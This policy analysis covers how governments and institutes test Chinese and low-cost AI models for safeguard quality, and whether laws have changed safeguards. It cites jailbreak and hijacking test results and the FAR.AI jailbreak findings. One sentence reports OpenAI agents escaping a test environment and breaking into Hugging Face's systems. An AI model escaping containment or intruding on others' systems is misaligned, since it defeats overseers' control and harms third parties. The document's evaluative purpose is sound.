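The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, runs a voluntary testing programme. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". For its 2026 safety evaluations, it invited companies to register models, planned the tests for June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

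CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models, so they would have told a customer choosing among the three companies little. It also found that attacks tripled the rate of harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. Anonymous ratings could alert a regulator to a problem, but they put no pressure on the company responsible.

### How fast governments test, and whom

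The American and British institutes name the models they test, and they have become much faster.

| Model | Released | Results published | Safeguard results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Jailbreaks and hijacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Jailbreaks, hijacking, biology and hacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Hacking only, without a refusal rate |

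The Just Security essay reports that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months while its leaders hesitated.

The faster tests were less broad. UK AISI and CAISI ran a selective set of hacking tests on Kimi K3, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 more broadly but published the results nine days after finishing the assessment. By then, Moonshot had released K3, which is better at hacking, the day before. Buyers who wait for a thorough government test will often get results for a model that has already been surpassed.

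Just Security mainly criticizes governments for examining American models closely while giving Chinese ones "a free pass". The UK institute's published work covered only US systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed on its own. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute's comparison of open and closed models, which included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, was its first public analysis of the gap between them.

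The complaint fits Britain better than the United States, where CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025. The essay's claim that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish much is also overstated, since DeepSeek itself published R1's 85.9% unsafe-answer rate. Its description of Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak" doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which refused most malicious hacking requests.

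Governments have paid even less attention to hosts, and none appears to have tested several hosts of the same model. CAISI has used American budget models mainly for cost comparisons. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust CAISI operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. Testing the hosts of a popular open model would cost a small part of that, since testers could send the same requests to all of them.

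Two public scorecards compare companies more broadly. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices. A disclosure score is a poor guide to how well safeguards work, because DeepSeek would deserve credit for publishing its 85.9% result while a company that hid a better one would not.

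### Who gains from stricter rules

Companies that sell expensive models have a commercial reason to call cheap ones dangerous. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that large US labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with strong hacking skills would make threats grow faster, and linked to the launch page of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that, weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

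This charge fits the state laws poorly, because their thresholds bind the largest American companies and exempt most of their cheaper rivals. It is a better fit for proposals to restrict Chinese models. The Just Security essay suggests that the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting these models, and it lists the displacement of American open-source developers among the harms the models cause. A ban on that ground would protect US companies from competition whether or not the banned models had good safeguards.

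The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise mixes safety with industrial policy. Its joint report on Chinese models finds that cost is one of the main reasons American businesses adopt them and that much of their use is hard to track. The first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Tracking which models companies run would help investigators after an attack, but a cheaper American model would not necessarily have better safeguards.

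The other objection is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose a framework, incident reports and a yearly audit cost $2 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, 1.9% for Z.ai in 2025 and 20% for a host with $10 million in sales. The host would have to raise its prices or leave the market, and its customers might move to a less careful host abroad. This is a good reason to exempt small firms from audits, but a much weaker reason to exempt them from publishing how often their service answers harmful requests, since Cisco's test of R1 cost less than $50.

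### Whether any of this has changed a safeguard

The state laws do little to help buyers judge safeguard quality, because they require disclosure about catastrophic misuse but not about ordinary agent hijacking, which matters more to buyers. Government hijacking tests are more useful to them, as is the information that the EU requires providers to give businesses that build on their models, although the EU exempts many open-source models from this duty.

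The EU requirement to reduce systemic risks is the clearest attempt to address harm to third parties, and New York's fines for breaking a published framework may also help. Incident reports are less likely to help, because California will publish them only in anonymised, aggregated form, starting in January 2027.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, both within about three months of the joint assessment of Kimi K3. These are the clearest changes by low-cost developers, but neither company is known to have said the tests were the reason.

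European law may have influenced DeepSeek's risk policy, "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", which the company published in December, about three months after the Commission's first information requests. Systemic risk is the EU's term for its strictest tier, and Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro also used the term in November. However, ChinaTechNews reports that the policy draws its red lines from a framework Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Chinese expectations could equally explain the policy.

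Signing the EU's code alone does not seem to have been enough to prevent jailbreaks. Google and xAI both committed to its safety chapter, but in tests run in July 2026, a year after the code appeared, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each company's flagship model. The Commission could not fine anyone until the following month, so repeating the tests on the companies' next flagships would give an early indication of whether enforcement makes a difference.
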